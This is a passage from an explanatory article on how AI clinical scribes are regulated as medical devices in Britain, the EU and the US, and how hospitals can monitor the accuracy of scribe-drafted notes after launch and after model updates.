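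The guidance lists automation bias and changes in the conversation with patients among the risks, but leaves each organisation to decide how to measure them. Under the guidance, suppliers must meet the requirements even during a pilot, and pilots can last no more than four months. That is long enough to measure time and eye contact, but too short to measure burnout at 12 months, so monitoring would have to continue after the purchase.

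NHS England's January announcement said that scribes could save two or three minutes per consultation and let doctors spend up to a quarter more time with their patients, while also freeing time to see other patients. Doctors can't use the same minutes for both longer appointments and additional ones. Clinics that record visit numbers and appointment lengths from the start will be able to see how the saved time was used.

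### When a scribe counts as a medical device

Medical device rules could force manufacturers to monitor their products, but many AI scribes fall outside those rules. In July 2026 the British regulator, the MHRA, published guidance on which scribes are medical devices. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) explains that products meant to support diagnosis or treatment, or to act automatically, are devices, while some that only transcribe and summarise conversations, draft letters or suggest clinical codes for a clinician to review are not.

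The Royal College of Physicians objected that this depends heavily on what a manufacturer says its product is for. Two similar scribes could face different rules because their makers market them differently, and more responsibility would fall on clinicians and hospitals. The objection seems right about notes, since a summary that leaves out an allergy can affect treatment even if its maker calls it administrative. But full device regulation could slow corrections as well as risky new features.

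NHS England's letter partly fills the gap by telling boards to secure the right to monitor performance and deal with new risks throughout a contract, including when the AI model is updated. A hospital can use that right to insist on a new test before the update reaches everyone.

It is less clear how the EU will treat scribes, and the law firm Bristows sees signs of continuing uncertainty. The British guidance doesn't apply in Northern Ireland, which follows EU device law, so a product that isn't a medical device in Great Britain might be one there.

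A 2016 US law exempts some record-keeping and administrative software from medical device regulation, as well as decision support software if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations. An AI scribe that only drafts notes is probably exempt, but one that recommends treatment may not be. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that without regulation, vendors have little commercial reason to publish safety data. They suggest mandatory incident reports and a new evaluation when the underlying model changes.

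In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a group of health systems and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance advising American hospitals to monitor the quality of AI tools after launch and report safety problems. For discharge summaries, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* recommends the PDQI-9 for human feedback and a separate check of how many known facts a summary includes. It also has entries for how often to monitor the tool and whether the developer or the hospital is responsible. These measures would reveal if the summaries got worse, but not if doctors began reading them less carefully.

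### Can evaluation keep up?

Hospitals may object that this evaluation is too slow and expensive for software that changes every few months. By the time a year-long trial ends, the vendor may have replaced the model twice. Cresswell and colleagues make a similar point about conventional trials and call for rapid assessment while a tool is in use. Small clinics also have no statisticians, and the hours clinicians spend on evaluation reduce the time the scribe was supposed to save them.

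Much of this is true of the full table, but a hospital can measure a small part of it continuously. Audit logs and many patient surveys already exist. *Beyond Time Saved* proposes adding at least one standard communication question to those surveys. A tick in the record is enough to log a refusal. Every three months, a few clinicians could check drafts containing planted errors.

The form that Taylor and colleagues developed would be a good start for measuring accuracy. Physicians mark whether a draft contains misplaced, missing or invented details, or biased language, and rate how dangerous each error would be if nobody corrected it. Entering the answers took a median of 38 seconds. If 200 clinicians in a hospital each rated one draft a week, entering their answers would take about two hours a week in total.

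Not every clinician would respond. The 31 physicians at Davis were supposed to rate 20 notes each, or 620 in all, but completed 356 despite reminders. If half of the 200 clinicians replied, the hospital would still have more than 400 ratings a month. That should usually be enough to notice if the share of drafts with a serious error doubled from 5% to 10%. Physicians can't report errors they overlook, so someone else still has to audit a sample of signed notes.

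Free-text complaints can reveal problems that a form doesn't cover. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), physicians reported that scribes recorded vaccinations incorrectly, confused patients' names or gender, and mistook who was speaking when several people came to the visit. Complaints can't be used to calculate an error rate, because busy clinicians don't report everything, but three about vaccinations in one week would be a reason to check the tool's latest update.

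A language model could score the practice consultations after every update. Scoring 100 notes would cost about $5 and take under 40 minutes, at five cents and 22 seconds per note. The hospital would have to keep the scoring model and its instructions the same, because Fox and colleagues found that changing only the model that reviewed the notes raised the share found to have errors from 27.8% to 54.8%. If the hospital has to replace the scoring model, it should score one set of notes with both the old and new models, so that it doesn't mistake stricter scoring for a decline in the scribe's performance.

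Continuous monitoring shows that something changed but not why. When the tool is updated, the hospital could look for the cause by asking the vendor to give the new version to a random half of its clinicians for two weeks, then comparing the two groups before everyone gets it. Such a trial would be quick and inexpensive because the results come from logs and forms already in use, though it would miss rare errors.

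Slow studies can also stay relevant after an AI scribe's model is updated. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but doctors who use it still type less and have to check its drafts. If a 12-month study found that doctors remember their patients less well when they stop typing, that result would probably still apply after two updates. A hospital can therefore repeat the quick measures often and do the slow studies once, then again if the scribe starts doing something new, such as suggesting diagnoses during the visit.
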